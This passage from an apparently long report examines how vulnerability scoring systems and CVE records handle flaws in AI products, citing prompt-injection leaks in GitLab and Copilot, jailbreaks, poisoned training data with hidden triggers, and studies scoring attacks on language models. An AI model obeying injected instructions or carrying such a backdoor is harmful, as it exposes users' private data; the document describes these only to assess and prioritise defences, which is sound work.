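NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an application's input. The database works as intended, and the application that passed the commands on is at fault. NVIDIA would also ask whether the issue in a proposed record is unique to one model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. A record stating that a model is open to jailbreaks would fail this test, because other models are too.

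A prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for software developers, fits NVIDIA's view well. It let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that only certain users should see. The record, as CIRCL reproduces it, names GitLab's product and lists the first safe version in each affected release line, so customers know what to install. The matching entry in the weakness catalogue also places the fault in how a product builds its prompts.

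One objection to NVIDIA's claim that a model working as trained has no vulnerability is that a faulty program also runs exactly as its code dictates. People call the program faulty because it does something its makers meant to prevent, and so does a model that complies with a request its developer trained it to refuse. NVIDIA could reply that a programmer can correct the faulty line, while nobody can remove susceptibility to jailbreaks in general. That reply works for the general weakness, but it is less convincing for a particular attack that succeeds against one version of a model and fails against the next.

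If a hundred companies build products on a model version with such a flaw, all hundred inherit it, and only the developer can retrain the model. Separate records for each application would hide the common cause, and companies whose products nobody had tested would get no warning. With ordinary software, a flaw in a shared library can have one record that every affected product refers to. *No CVE, No Problem*, by the security vendor Zafran, argues that the lack of comparable identifiers for AI problems delays repairs.

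NVIDIA accepts one exception. A CVE record may make sense if someone deliberately poisons the training data so that a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour, because the resulting weights are a distinct thing that people can track. NVIDIA therefore accepts that a set of weights can be the right thing to name. The remaining disagreement is over whether an accidental weakness can be equally specific and repeatable.

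The people who run the CVE system haven't agreed on which AI cases deserve a record either. Its AI working group surveyed members on the question and got "surprisingly mixed results", according to minutes (CVE Program, 2025). A board member had already warned that without clear limits, outside organisations might define the scope themselves (CVE Program, 2024). The same discussion covered records for cloud flaws that need no action from customers, a practice that Microsoft and later Google had begun to promote. The Copilot record is of this kind, so customers' inability to patch a hosted model is not by itself a reason to deny a flaw a record.

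NVIDIA's argument is stronger against scores for models than against identifiers for them. An identifier would let many deployers learn that they share a problem. But a single score for the model would have to cover both the museum and the manufacturer, whose scores in the example range from 0.0 to 9.6. A reasonable compromise would be for the model's record to describe the flaw and the conditions under which it does damage, and for each deployer to work out its own score.

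### Decision trees instead of a number

Some organisations decide what to do about a flaw without giving it a numerical score. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree in which the user's answers to a few questions lead to an action. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes the result as a rating of risk to the particular stakeholder, in contrast to technical severity. A supplier and a customer can therefore use different trees for the same flaw and reach different decisions without either being wrong.

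The US cybersecurity agency CISA sets out its version in *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)*. The outcome depends on whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, how much technical damage it does, whether they can automate the attack, how much the organisation's mission depends on the affected system and how far public well-being would suffer. The four outcomes are Track, Track*, Attend and Act. Act means that the organisation's leaders should get involved and fix the flaw as soon as possible.

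A decision tree has no weights or decimal scores, so users don't have to judge whether a 9.6 is really worse than a 9.3. It also can't rank two flaws that reach the same outcome. That is fine for an agency deciding what to do this week, but a drawback for anyone who wants to rank flaws across many AI products.

In June 2026 CISA made a similar method compulsory for US federal civilian agencies. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, sets deadlines for repairs from four questions:

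- Is the vulnerable asset publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain partial or total control of the asset?

None of the four questions is about a CVSS score. CISA answers the last three for every CVE identifier and leaves the first to the agency. Deadlines run from 3 to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, and some low-risk flaws can wait until the next major upgrade. The deadline can change with the circumstances, for instance if an agency takes a system off the internet. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine welcomes the approach but concedes that it can become an excuse for putting off repairs indefinitely. The piece recommends that organisations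 record their reasons for each delay and review the delay.

### Which of the four questions an outsider can answer

The directive also covers cloud services that agencies use, and IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) notes that those agencies remain responsible for them. An agency that uses a hosted AI assistant is therefore responsible for a system it can't inspect.

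Anyone can look up whether a flaw is in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. But the catalogue lists flaws by CVE identifier, so a jailbreak without a CVE record gets a "no" however often attackers have used it. Most of the evidence that would justify a listing is in the developer's and deployers' logs. The dispute over model records matters in practice because CISA's other two answers are also tied to identifiers.

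Of the four questions, an outside tester can investigate automation most directly. If a script can repeat the attack from start to finish, the attack can be automated. A failed attempt is less informative, because the provider may have blocked the tester's account for sending too many requests, while a patient attacker with many accounts would get through. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. Its rules become mandatory for certified services on 7 December 2026, the date by which agencies must start meeting the directive's deadlines. The assumption resembles NVD's worst-case rule, but here it answers only one of the four questions.

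Public exposure is obvious for the museum's chatbot but much less so for the law firm's assistant. MeriTalk quotes a CISA official, Jay Gazlay, who urged agencies to put internet-facing systems first and said that a flaw in an internal system may deserve a different response. The law firm's assistant looks internal because only employees can log in, but anyone can send it text by email. Someone who judges exposure by checking network addresses could miss this route and call the assistant unexposed. A researcher who knew that the assistant reads outside mail would recognize the exposure, but only the firm can confirm that it does.

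Technical impact is the hardest question to answer from outside. "Control of the asset" has a fairly clear meaning for a server but a less clear one for an AI service. An attacker might dictate every word of the model's output without controlling the machine it runs on, or might control one payment tool and nothing else. The answer depends on what counts as the asset and what the deployer has connected to it.

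CISA's own answers show how unclear the question can be. *Unlocking Vulnrichment*, CISA's introduction to the programme that publishes these answers, contrasts full control of a system with "mere information disclosure". The public descriptions of the Copilot and GitLab flaws mention only disclosure, but CISA rated the technical impact of both as total. The GitLab rating appears in CISA's entry in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. CISA's analysts may have treated a sufficiently complete leak as total, or assumed that an attacker who can steer the assistant controls it.

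## How far scorers agree and what scores can be calibrated against

Analysts at Microsoft, NVD and CISA disagreed about how far the damage from the Copilot flaw went. One case can't show whether such disagreements are common or who is usually right. Researchers have studied both questions for ordinary software, where the flaws are familiar and the scoring rules were written for them. AI products are probably harder to score, so the results below are more likely to be too optimistic for AI than too pessimistic.

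### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

Besides agreement and calibration, researchers measure accuracy, which is how close a score comes to a reference chosen as correct, such as an expert panel's score. Measuring agreement requires only a second score for the same flaw, from another scorer or from the same scorer later. Calibration requires data on an outcome, such as money lost, to check whether flaws with equal scores were equally serious.

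Suppose two people score two flaws, and attackers later use both:

| Flaw | Scorer A | Scorer B | Expert panel | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an office assistant | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | $50,000 |
| In a payroll database | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | $500,000 |

The scorers agree perfectly, but they aren't accurate, because both are two points above the panel. Their scores aren't calibrated either, since 8.0 goes with a loss of $50,000 in one product and ten times as much in the other. If they adopted the panel's scores, they would be perfectly accurate, but a 6.0 would still cover both losses. And if each flaw had cost $500,000, the two 8.0s would have meant the same thing even though the panel disagreed with them. (A real test would need many flaws at each score, since two losses can differ by chance.)

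Most of the research measures agreement or accuracy, not calibration, because it is easier to find scorers and a reference than records of outcomes.

### The questions that split scorers

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 CVSS users who had used the system for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four of eight real flaws from short descriptions. The researchers focused on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope, three metrics that experienced scorers had told them cause arguments. They worked out the correct answers from similar cases in FIRST's published examples.

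| Flaw | Metric | Correct answer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious PDF in Adobe Acrobat | Attack Vector | Local | About 60% |
| Malicious PDF in Google Chrome | Attack Vector | Network | About 70% |
| Interception of a banking app's traffic | Attack Vector | Network | About 60% |
| Malicious code on a website, triggered by a special link | User Interaction | Required | 76% |
| Malicious code stored on a web page | User Interaction | Required | 58% |

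The results for Scope were worse. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. The correct answer was Unchanged for three of these flaws and Changed for the other two, but the split was almost the same every time, so the answers gave very little information about the flaws. One participant commented, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." With a 60–40 split, two scorers picked at random agree 52% of the time, compared with 50% for two coin tosses.

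These disagreements can change a score a lot. The correct vector for the Acrobat flaw gives 7.8. Choosing Network instead of Local raises it to 8.8, choosing Changed instead of Unchanged raises it to 8.6, and making both mistakes raises it to 9.6. About two in five participants made each mistake, so the same flaw could easily be rated High or Critical.

Scope was also one of the two metrics that Microsoft and NVD scored differently for Copilot. Experienced scorers split on Scope even when they all read the same description, so Microsoft and NVD may have disagreed partly about what the metric means, and not only because Microsoft knows its own product. The survey covered only version 3.1, so it can't show whether scorers agree more under version 4.0, which has no Scope metric.

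The survey was in one way an easy test for outside scorers. Wunder and colleagues left the other five metrics out of their main analysis because the answers depend too much on context, such as how people usually install the software. Participants' comments support this, with 67 complaints about missing context for the three damage metrics, 18 for Attack Complexity and 16 for Privileges Required, but only 20 in total for the three metrics under study. So the split answers above come mostly from people reading the rules differently. Someone scoring a closed AI product has the same problem and also lacks facts.

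#### The same scorer nine months later

Nine months after the survey, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, mixed with two they hadn't seen before. Wunder and colleagues report that 68% of them changed the severity rating of at least one original flaw. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The share ranged from 34% for a web server that reveals its version number to 56% for a router that lacks a protective setting on its cookies.

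A rating here is a label such as Medium or High. Moving a score from 6.9 to 7.0 changes the rating, but moving it from 7.0 to 8.9 doesn't, so the percentages don't measure how far the scores moved. They do show that people often contradict themselves, which limits how much two people can be expected to agree.

The web server and router weaknesses can each help an attacker who has found some other flaw, but neither does damage by itself. Under the rules, a weakness that does no damage scores 0.0, but fewer than one participant in ten gave either weakness a zero. One explained that a zero for the web server wouldn't represent how severe it was, and another picked an attack vector that made no sense for the flaw because it brought the score down to Low. Scorers may well adjust their answers in the same way when the formula returns 0.0 for a jailbreak they think is serious.

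#### Whether experience helps

Years of using CVSS made no measurable difference to how many answers participants got right, and neither did FIRST's training courses. People who used the official documents while scoring did better. Most don't use them, and about 30% had never read them. The median time for an assessment was five minutes. Only 38% knew that Availability covers the operation of the service and not the data in it. All the personal factors together explained about 12% of the variation in performance, so Wunder and colleagues mainly blame unclear metrics and scattered documentation.

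Published scores may be more consistent than these results suggest. The participants scored alone from a paragraph of text, whereas at work they often know the product well, and 55% said that colleagues always or often review their scores. But a researcher reporting a flaw from outside the developer may have no colleague to ask and no more than a paragraph of information.

### Identical descriptions with different scores

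The survey tested individuals, whereas Zhang, Cai and colleagues examined the public database in *The Flaw Within*. They searched 124,034 NVD entries with version 3 scores, up to March 2023, for flaws described in the same way but scored differently.

The researchers found 2,234 groups of entries with word-for-word identical descriptions, and in 528 of these groups (24%) the scores differed. They then used language software to group descriptions that mean the same thing in different words, and found 12,866 entries in groups with inconsistent scores, about a tenth of the whole set. That count can include correct scores, because one odd score puts every entry in its group on the list. When the researchers sorted a sample of 1,000 entries by hand, the software's grouping matched theirs 79% of the time.

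Privileges Required was the most frequent source of inconsistency. It differed in 39% of the inconsistent groups with identical text and in about half of those with equivalent text. Scope seldom differed, although Wunder and colleagues' participants split on it almost at random. This is probably because analysts at one organisation settle on a habit for scoring Scope. That makes the organisation's scores easier to compare with each other, but not with scores from a vendor that has a different habit.

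Two of the researchers' examples show why inconsistent scores are hard to interpret. In one, two entries for Cisco products had the same description, which said that the attacker has to persuade a user to click a link. One entry listed User Interaction as Required and scored 5.4. The other listed it as None, which was a mistake, and scored 4.3 because its damage answers were lower.

The other example involved three flaws in Data Protector, a backup product from HPE. All three entries had the same sentence about remote code execution, but the scores were 9.8, 7.5 and 5.5. Zhang and colleagues read the technical write-ups and found that the scores were correct and the error was in the descriptions. One flaw let a remote attacker take over the machine, one let a remote attacker shut down the service, and one only let someone already on the machine gain more privileges. The researchers suspect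 that an analyst copied the first description into the other two entries.

Before checking the write-ups, the researchers had taken a majority vote on each metric to find the most plausible answers. The resulting vector scores 9.1 and fits none of the three flaws, because the vote blended the correct scores of three different flaws that the public record described as one. Combining scores can cancel out careless mistakes, but only if all the scores are for the same flaw, and someone with only the public record couldn't have known that these weren't.

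### Scoring from a description alone

In two experiments, scorers had only the public description, much like someone who reads about a flaw in a hosted AI product and can't test it.

Allodi and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, asked 73 people to score 30 flaws in 90 minutes. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students specialising in security, and 19 security professionals. None had scored with CVSS version 3 before. The researchers compared their answers with those of the expert group that maintains CVSS. They left out the Scope metric because, according to Wunder and colleagues, even the experts were still debating how to answer it.

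Participants got roughly 30% to 60% of the answers wrong, depending on the group and the metric. Most mistakes were one step off, such as Low instead of High, and the final scores were close to the experts' on average. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, so the score for any particular flaw may still be wrong.

Participants who knew about security were 30% to 60% less likely to make a mistake than those who didn't. But the professionals did no better than the security students, except on User Interaction. Among the professionals, more years of experience went with fewer mistakes on User Interaction and Privileges Required, and knowledge of attack techniques went with far fewer on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity. The link with experience seems to conflict with Wunder and colleagues, who found no effect. But the two studies measured different things, and the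 link comes from only the 13 professionals who filled in a questionnaire about their background. Neither study gives much reason to trust a score more because the scorer is senior.

All three groups also gave higher scores than the experts to flaws that NVD had filed as lacking enough information to classify. NVD's worst-case rule for undisclosed details raises scores too, but people seem to score higher when details are missing even if nobody tells them to. So the less a vendor discloses, the more an outsider may overrate the flaw.

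#### What language models recover from the text

In *From Description to Score*, Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on six language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered the eight CVSS questions for more than 31,000 CVEs based on their descriptions. The researchers compared these answers with the vectors in the CVE records, and GPT-5 did best overall.

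Some answers are so common that a scorer can do well by always giving them. For example, 84% of the flaws had Low Attack Complexity. The table below therefore compares GPT-5 with a baseline that always picks the most common answer. The last column is the share of the baseline's mistakes that GPT-5 avoided.

| Metric | Baseline correct | GPT-5 correct | Baseline's mistakes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
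| User Interaction | 63% | 89% | 70% |
| Integrity | 37% | 78% | 65% |
| Confidentiality | 45% | 76% | 56% |
| Attack Vector | 73% | 88% | 56% |
| Availability | 40% | 68% | 47% |
| Privileges Required | 50% | 72% | 44% |
| Scope | 68% | 77% | 27% |
| Attack Complexity | 84% | 85% | 5% |

GPT-5 could usually tell from the text whether a victim has to do something and whether data can be altered. It could tell almost nothing about how complex the attack is, and not much about whether the damage crosses a security boundary. A score depends on all eight metrics, so with 79% accuracy per metric, GPT-5 would get all eight right only about 15% of the time if its mistakes were independent. The real figure is probably higher, since mistakes on related metrics tend to occur together, but fully correct answers may still be uncommon.

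The researchers conclude that the descriptions often lack the necessary facts. The best evidence is that the models failed on the same flaws. All six were wrong about Availability for 28.7% of the flaws and about Attack Complexity for 17.9%. Combining the models' answers helped little, adding three percentage points for Scope and about one or less for every other metric. Adding the product name and the type of weakness didn't help either.

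When asked to explain a small sample of its mistakes, GPT-4o attributed them to missing details, such as the privileges an attacker needs. This is weak evidence, because a model can produce a plausible explanation unrelated to why it gave its answer.

The models may also share failures because they picked up the same bad habits from similar training text. The recorded vectors could also be wrong. People scored those flaws, and people split 60–40 on Scope, so a scorer who matches the record 77% of the time may be doing about as well as the record allows. The tested models are also no longer the newest. A better model might read an ambiguous sentence more sensibly, but it still couldn't know about a permission the sentence doesn't mention.

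An outsider who can test the product can answer some of these questions more easily than the models could. Privileges Required was hard for the models to score, but a researcher with a trial account can often see what access an attack needs. Scope is hard for both because it depends on the product's internal design.

Jafarikhah and colleagues found that language models scored flaws much more accurately when the prompt included the CVE identifier, because the models recalled the published vector instead of working it out. The researchers removed the identifiers for the main test but couldn't rule out that the models still recognised some flaws. If a customer asks a chatbot to score a well-known flaw, the answer may look independent while repeating the vendor's score.

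### What scores could be calibrated against

In all of these studies, "correct" means an answer matches what other people chose. Testing whether an 8.0 is as serious in one product as in another requires a measure outside the scoring system. The three main candidates are whether attackers exploit the flaw, how much damage they do, and what a panel of experts thinks.

#### Exploitation

Exploitation is the easiest to look up, thanks to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, used this catalogue to compare four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024:

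- CVSS, with base scores from Microsoft's own security team.
- SSVC, the decision tree whose outcomes run from Track to Act. A security team applied CISA's version three times, for low, medium and high impact on an organisation's mission and on public well-being.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes. It estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.
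- The Exploitability Index, a research tool that rates how likely exploitation is from a flaw's description and the product's history.

The four systems hardly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was never above 0.03. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four lists. The low agreement is less alarming because the systems have different purposes. CVSS rates how bad a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely an attack is, and SSVC recommends what to do. A flaw with a severity of 9 need not have a 90% chance of attack, but kappa counts every such mismatch as disagreement. The finding mostly shows that one kind of score shouldn't be swapped for another.

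The comparison also showed how coarse CVSS scores are. So many flaws had the same score that a list of Microsoft's top 20 had to include 198 of them, and even perfect calibration would not break those ties.

Attackers had exploited 13 of the 600 flaws, according to CISA's catalogue. Microsoft had scored 12 of the 13 at 7.0 or above, but it had also scored more than half of all 600 that high, so fewer than 4% of the high-scoring flaws were in the catalogue. Koscinski and colleagues argue that all 13 should have scored above 9 because attackers were using them. That doesn't follow, and it is hard to reconcile with their own advice to keep severity separate from likelihood. Attackers may constantly use a moderately severe flaw because it is easy to exploit and the product is popular, yet ignore a disastrous one in a product that few people run.

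The researchers also criticize EPSS. Of the 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue at the time, they found that only 20% had reached a predicted probability of 0.5 before they were listed. Another 22% had no EPSS score before listing. This shows that people who wait for a high EPSS score will miss most exploited flaws, but it doesn't show that EPSS is badly calibrated. If EPSS gives 10,000 flaws a 2% chance each and attackers exploit 200 of them, its forecasts are well calibrated even though every exploited flaw had a low score. A calibration test has to start with all the flaws that received a given score, not just the exploited ones, and count how many of them attackers exploited.

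The catalogue is even less useful for AI products because it omits jailbreaks that have no CVE record. When a vendor hosts the product and fixes a flaw before disclosing it, as Microsoft did with Copilot, attackers may never be able to exploit it. The lack of exploitation then doesn't show whether 9.3 or 7.5 was the better score, because it reflects how quickly the vendor fixed the flaw.

#### Damage

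Actual damage is much closer to what severity means. If researchers knew how much harm each exploited flaw had done, they could check whether flaws with equal scores did equal harm. Koscinski and colleagues call the lack of such data a significant barrier to research and want someone to collect records of the real impact on affected organisations.

Better records would help calibrate severity scores, but they wouldn't be enough. They would cover only flaws that attackers had used, while a severity score estimates what would happen if a flaw were used. Scores can also change the outcome. If companies repair flaws scored 9.8 within days and leave those scored 6.5 for months, the lower-scored flaws may do more damage, and the scores would look wrong because people had acted on them. The damage also depends on where the product runs, so a researcher would have to compare similar deployments or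 adjust for the differences, which requires information that only the deployers have.

#### Expert panels

Allodi and colleagues used a panel because it can score any flaw, including one that nobody has exploited. But a panel only gives another opinion. FIRST fitted the version 3.1 formula to experts' judgements, so a match between scores and expert opinion doesn't show that the experts were right about the harm.

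Panels also need facts about the product they are scoring. Outsiders who don't know what Copilot can write to can only guess at the integrity impact, and if they all make the same guess, their agreement will look like confirmation. Panels seem most useful for questions of interpretation, such as whether an assistant's corrupted answer counts as altered data, and least useful for questions about how a closed product is built.

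### NIST's decision to rely on vendors' scores

NVD's scores provided a partial check on vendors until April 2026, when NIST stopped routinely adding its own score where the CNA has supplied one.

The reason was NIST's workload. Submissions of CVE records rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*. NIST's analysts processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. They now give priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue, flaws in software the US government uses, and flaws in certain kinds of critical software, such as operating systems and web browsers. Other new records go into the database marked "Not Scheduled", and the analysts will not work through the backlog of records from before March 2026. Anyone can email NIST to request a separate score, but Help Net Security notes that nobody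 knows how quickly it will respond.

AI assistants are not among the listed kinds of critical software, but a flaw in one could get priority if federal agencies use the product. Even then, the analysts would normally leave the vendor's score as the only one.

#### The case for using the vendor's score

Vendors know how their products are built. The studies above suggest that this knowledge matters, since scorers who had only a description did worst on the questions whose answers a vendor could look up.

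A second score from NVD was also a fairly noisy check on the vendor's. Experienced scorers disagree with each other, and with their own scores from nine months earlier, so many differences between a vendor's score and NVD's were probably meaningless. NIST describes the second score as duplicated effort, and if its analysts have time for only some of the records, it makes sense for them to score the ones that have no score.

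#### The case against

The vendor has an interest in how a flaw is scored. A low score is less embarrassing and puts less pressure on customers to interrupt their work for an update. A high score can also benefit the vendor, for instance by getting customers to install an update quickly or by making the vendor appear frank about its mistakes. Customers who see only one score can't tell whether either interest influenced it.

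Computer Weekly gives Microsoft as an example of the CNAs whose scores now stand alone. Not all CNAs have Microsoft's resources, and eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) warns that the data they supply can vary in quality and depth. Scores from hundreds of organisations with different habits are also harder to compare than scores from one team. If vendors answer the Scope question differently, two flaws with equal scores could differ in severity even if every vendor is honest.

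The bigger loss may be the ability to detect bias, which takes a long series of disagreements to show. If a vendor and NVD disagreed about 100 flaws and neither tended to score lower than the other, the vendor's score would be the lower one in about 40 to 60 cases. If it were lower in 75, chance would be a poor explanation. With far fewer second scores, this comparison can't be made for most new flaws.

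Even a clear pattern of a vendor scoring its flaws lower than NVD does wouldn't prove that the vendor was dishonest. NVD's analysts assume the worst when they lack details, so a vendor that knows about an extra layer of protection should sometimes give a lower score. A vendor that plays down its flaws would produce the same pattern. To tell the two apart, someone without a stake in the score would have to see the internal facts behind a sample of the vendor's answers. NVD's analysts never had that access, even when they scored everything.

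Researchers can also carry vendors' judgements into their own work without meaning to. Koscinski and colleagues took their CVSS scores from Microsoft, and Jafarikhah and colleagues treated the vectors in CVE records as correct. As more records have only a CNA's score, a language model trained or tested on them will count as accurate when it gives the scores vendors would have given. If vendors consistently underrate some kind of AI flaw, a model trained on their scores would learn to underrate it too, and its high measured accuracy would hide the error.

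## Software severity scores adapted to AI systems

FIRST designed CVSS for ordinary software, so its questions may not distinguish a minor attack on an AI model from a serious one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested this by scoring 56 published attacks on language models with CVSS and three other systems.

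### Four scoring systems and 56 attacks

The researchers chose eight attacks from each of seven classes. Two classes cover jailbreaks, with and without access to the model's internals. The others are prompt injection, evasion (altered inputs that make a model err), extraction of data from a model, inference of what the training data contained, and poisoning (tampering with training).

Besides CVSS version 3.1, they used the supplier's version of SSVC, whose most urgent outcome is "Immediate". They also used DREAD, an older Microsoft method that averages five marks, each out of ten, and OWASP Risk Rating, which combines 15 marks for likelihood and impact. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes software security guidance.

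Mansour Bahar and Wazan thought manual scoring could take experts months or years. They had three AI systems (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI) score the attacks, reviewed the systems' reasoning and averaged their answers. The last column below shows the share of the 1,540 possible pairs of attacks in which both attacks got the same rating.

| System | Ratings of the 56 attacks | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
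| OWASP Risk Rating | 14 Critical, 29 High, 13 Medium | 37% |
| CVSS | 2 Critical, 32 High, 22 Medium | 47% |
| DREAD | 34 High, 22 Medium | 51% |
| SSVC | 47 Immediate, 8 Scheduled, 1 Defer | 72% |

SSVC gives both attacks the same rating in 72% of pairs, so it would not help a developer decide which of the two to deal with first. If it had rated all 56 attacks Immediate, the developer would know that they all needed attention but not in what order.

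The CVSS numbers vary more than the labels, from 5.3 to 9.3, and only about a tenth of the pairs have the same score. CVSS therefore does rank the attacks, but the ranking depends on very few answers. Attack Vector was Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and Availability was None for all of them. In the evasion, extraction and inference classes, the eight vectors differ only on Attack Complexity, so each class has just two scores. In extraction, a simple attack gets 8.6 and a complex one 6.8. Attack Complexity is also the metric on which GPT-5 hardly beat a fixed guess when Jafarikhah and colleagues tested the model on ordinary software.

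Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured variation within each class, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) for numerical marks. That coefficient was below 10% for DREAD's damage mark in five of the seven classes. They concluded that existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models. They recommended more answer options, some use of success rates, and new metrics for harms such as misinformation.

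### Whether the low variation is a fault

Eight attacks that all reveal whether someone's record was in the training data may get similar scores because they are about equally serious. The researchers had no independent ranking of the attacks to compare with the scores, so low variation within a class doesn't prove that the scoring systems miss real differences.

The scoring method also affected how much the scores varied. When GPT-4o gave two attacks identical marks, the researchers asked for distinct evaluations, and it changed three marks by one point each, which added variation. Averaging three sets of answers probably reduced variation, because it pulls extreme marks towards the middle. How much the scores would have varied without these two steps is unknown.

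The researchers checked the method on nine older software flaws. The AI systems reproduced the published CVSS vector for seven of them but matched all the SSVC answers for only one. The systems may have memorized the CVSS vectors, as the models in Jafarikhah and colleagues' study did. The 56 attacks had no official vectors to memorize, so the method may have been less reliable on them than the check suggests.

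For three jailbreaks, the AI systems' scores under the two methods contradict each other. Under CVSS, the AI systems rated the impact on integrity High and the impact on confidentiality Low. Under the OWASP Risk Rating, they gave confidentiality 8 out of 10 and integrity between 1 and 3. A jailbreak that only produces forbidden text fits neither category well, so the AI systems seem to have picked integrity under CVSS and confidentiality under OWASP.

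Four of the 56 CVSS scores also don't follow from their vectors. Three attacks are scored 7.5 and a fourth 7.1, although all four have the same vector. Two jailbreaks listed at 7.2 should be 5.8, and one listed at 5.4 should be 3.7, which changes the severity labels of all three.

The study is therefore better evidence about the CVSS questions than about the 56 attacks. Several of the questions have nearly the same answer for every attack on a hosted model, which people could have worked out without AI scorers. It remains unclear how serious the attacks are relative to each other.

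*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (Fazelnia, Moshtari and Mirakhorli, 2024) proposes what a record of an AI flaw should contain. Because a score can become outdated as a system keeps learning, the paper recommends scoring the system again whenever its behaviour changes significantly. It also calls for metrics for properties such as resistance to poisoned data, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists a model's version, training data and components. Such a list would give outside scorers some of the facts they lack, but a developer's list couldn't show which tools each deployer has connected.

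Fazelnia and colleagues don't define the new metrics, and they call severity scoring an open problem. Their sample record gives an inference attack a score of 9.0 (Critical) because it exposes confidential information, affects many applications and is moderately easy to exploit. They don't show how they calculated the score from these reasons. The training data in the record is MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits, so it isn't clear what confidential information the attack would expose.

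### A formula for AI agents

OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) provides a full formula for scoring vulnerabilities in agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions through tools. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The idea behind AIVSS is that an agent's abilities can make an ordinary flaw much worse. In OWASP's example, a passive reporting tool has a database flaw. An autonomous agent with the same flaw might read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

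The scorer starts with a CVSS version 4.0 base score. OWASP rules out version 3.1 scores because the two versions measure damage differently. The scorer then rates the agent on ten factors, each worth 0 (None), 0.5 (Partial) or 1 (Full). The table gives OWASP's criteria for scores of 0 and 1, and the last column applies to a scorer who can only query the agent.

| Factor | None (0) | Full (1) | Can queries settle it? |
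|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in live or critical systems | In part |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as cloud or database control | Only a minimum |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Plain-language prompts drive planning and tool use | Usually |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Many signals drive its decisions | In part |
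| Non-determinism | Follows fixed rules | Varies widely, with weak guardrails | Usually |
| Opacity | Complete logs of its decisions | Nobody can trace why it acted | No |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions | In part |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on other roles or crosses between customers | Seldom |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | Seldom |
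| Self-modification | Fixed setup | Changes its tools or control flow, or writes and runs code | Seldom |

The sum of the ten factors determines how much of the distance between the CVSS score and 10 the agent adds:

```
Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (Factor sum / 10) × Threat multiplier
AIVSS  = (CVSS + Uplift) × Mitigation factor
```

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown a working exploit and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The default is 0.97, because OWASP thinks attackers can quickly turn a demonstration into a real attack on an agent. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or no protection, 0.83 for partial protection and 0.67 for strong, tested protection. The default is 1.00.

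These two multipliers bring likelihood and local protections into the score, so AIVSS is closer to a measure of risk than a CVSS base score is. The mitigation factor for strong protection is 0.67, which caps the score at 6.7, but a flaw still keeps two-thirds of its score even if the protection blocks it completely. OWASP chose 0.67 by consensus, calls it provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report data.

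#### One score worked through

In OWASP's mildest example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of a long-running online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The attack is complex and does only limited damage to confidentiality and integrity, so the CVSS score is 2.1 (Low).

OWASP rates the assistant Full on language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification. Autonomy is Partial, and tools, identity and multi-agent are None. The sum is 6.5, and both multipliers have their default values:

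```
Uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97  = 4.981
AIVSS  = (2.1 + 4.981) × 1.00      = 7.081, rounded to 7.1
```

The flaw's severity rating rises from Low to High, and more than two-thirds of the score comes from the agent. OWASP says that in such cases restricting the agent, for instance by shortening its memory, makes more sense than patching the flaw.

That is sensible advice for making an agent safer, since restrictions also limit flaws nobody has found yet. But it means the score depends mostly on the agent. A flaw in the same assistant with a CVSS score of 9.3 would get 9.7, so the gap between the two flaws shrinks from 7.2 points to less than 3. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0.0, which does no damage that CVSS can measure, would get 6.3. AIVSS could therefore give a nonzero score to a jailbreak that CVSS scores at zero, but the score would be the same whether the jailbreak produced a rude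 poem or real help with a weapon.

#### The same flaw scored from outside

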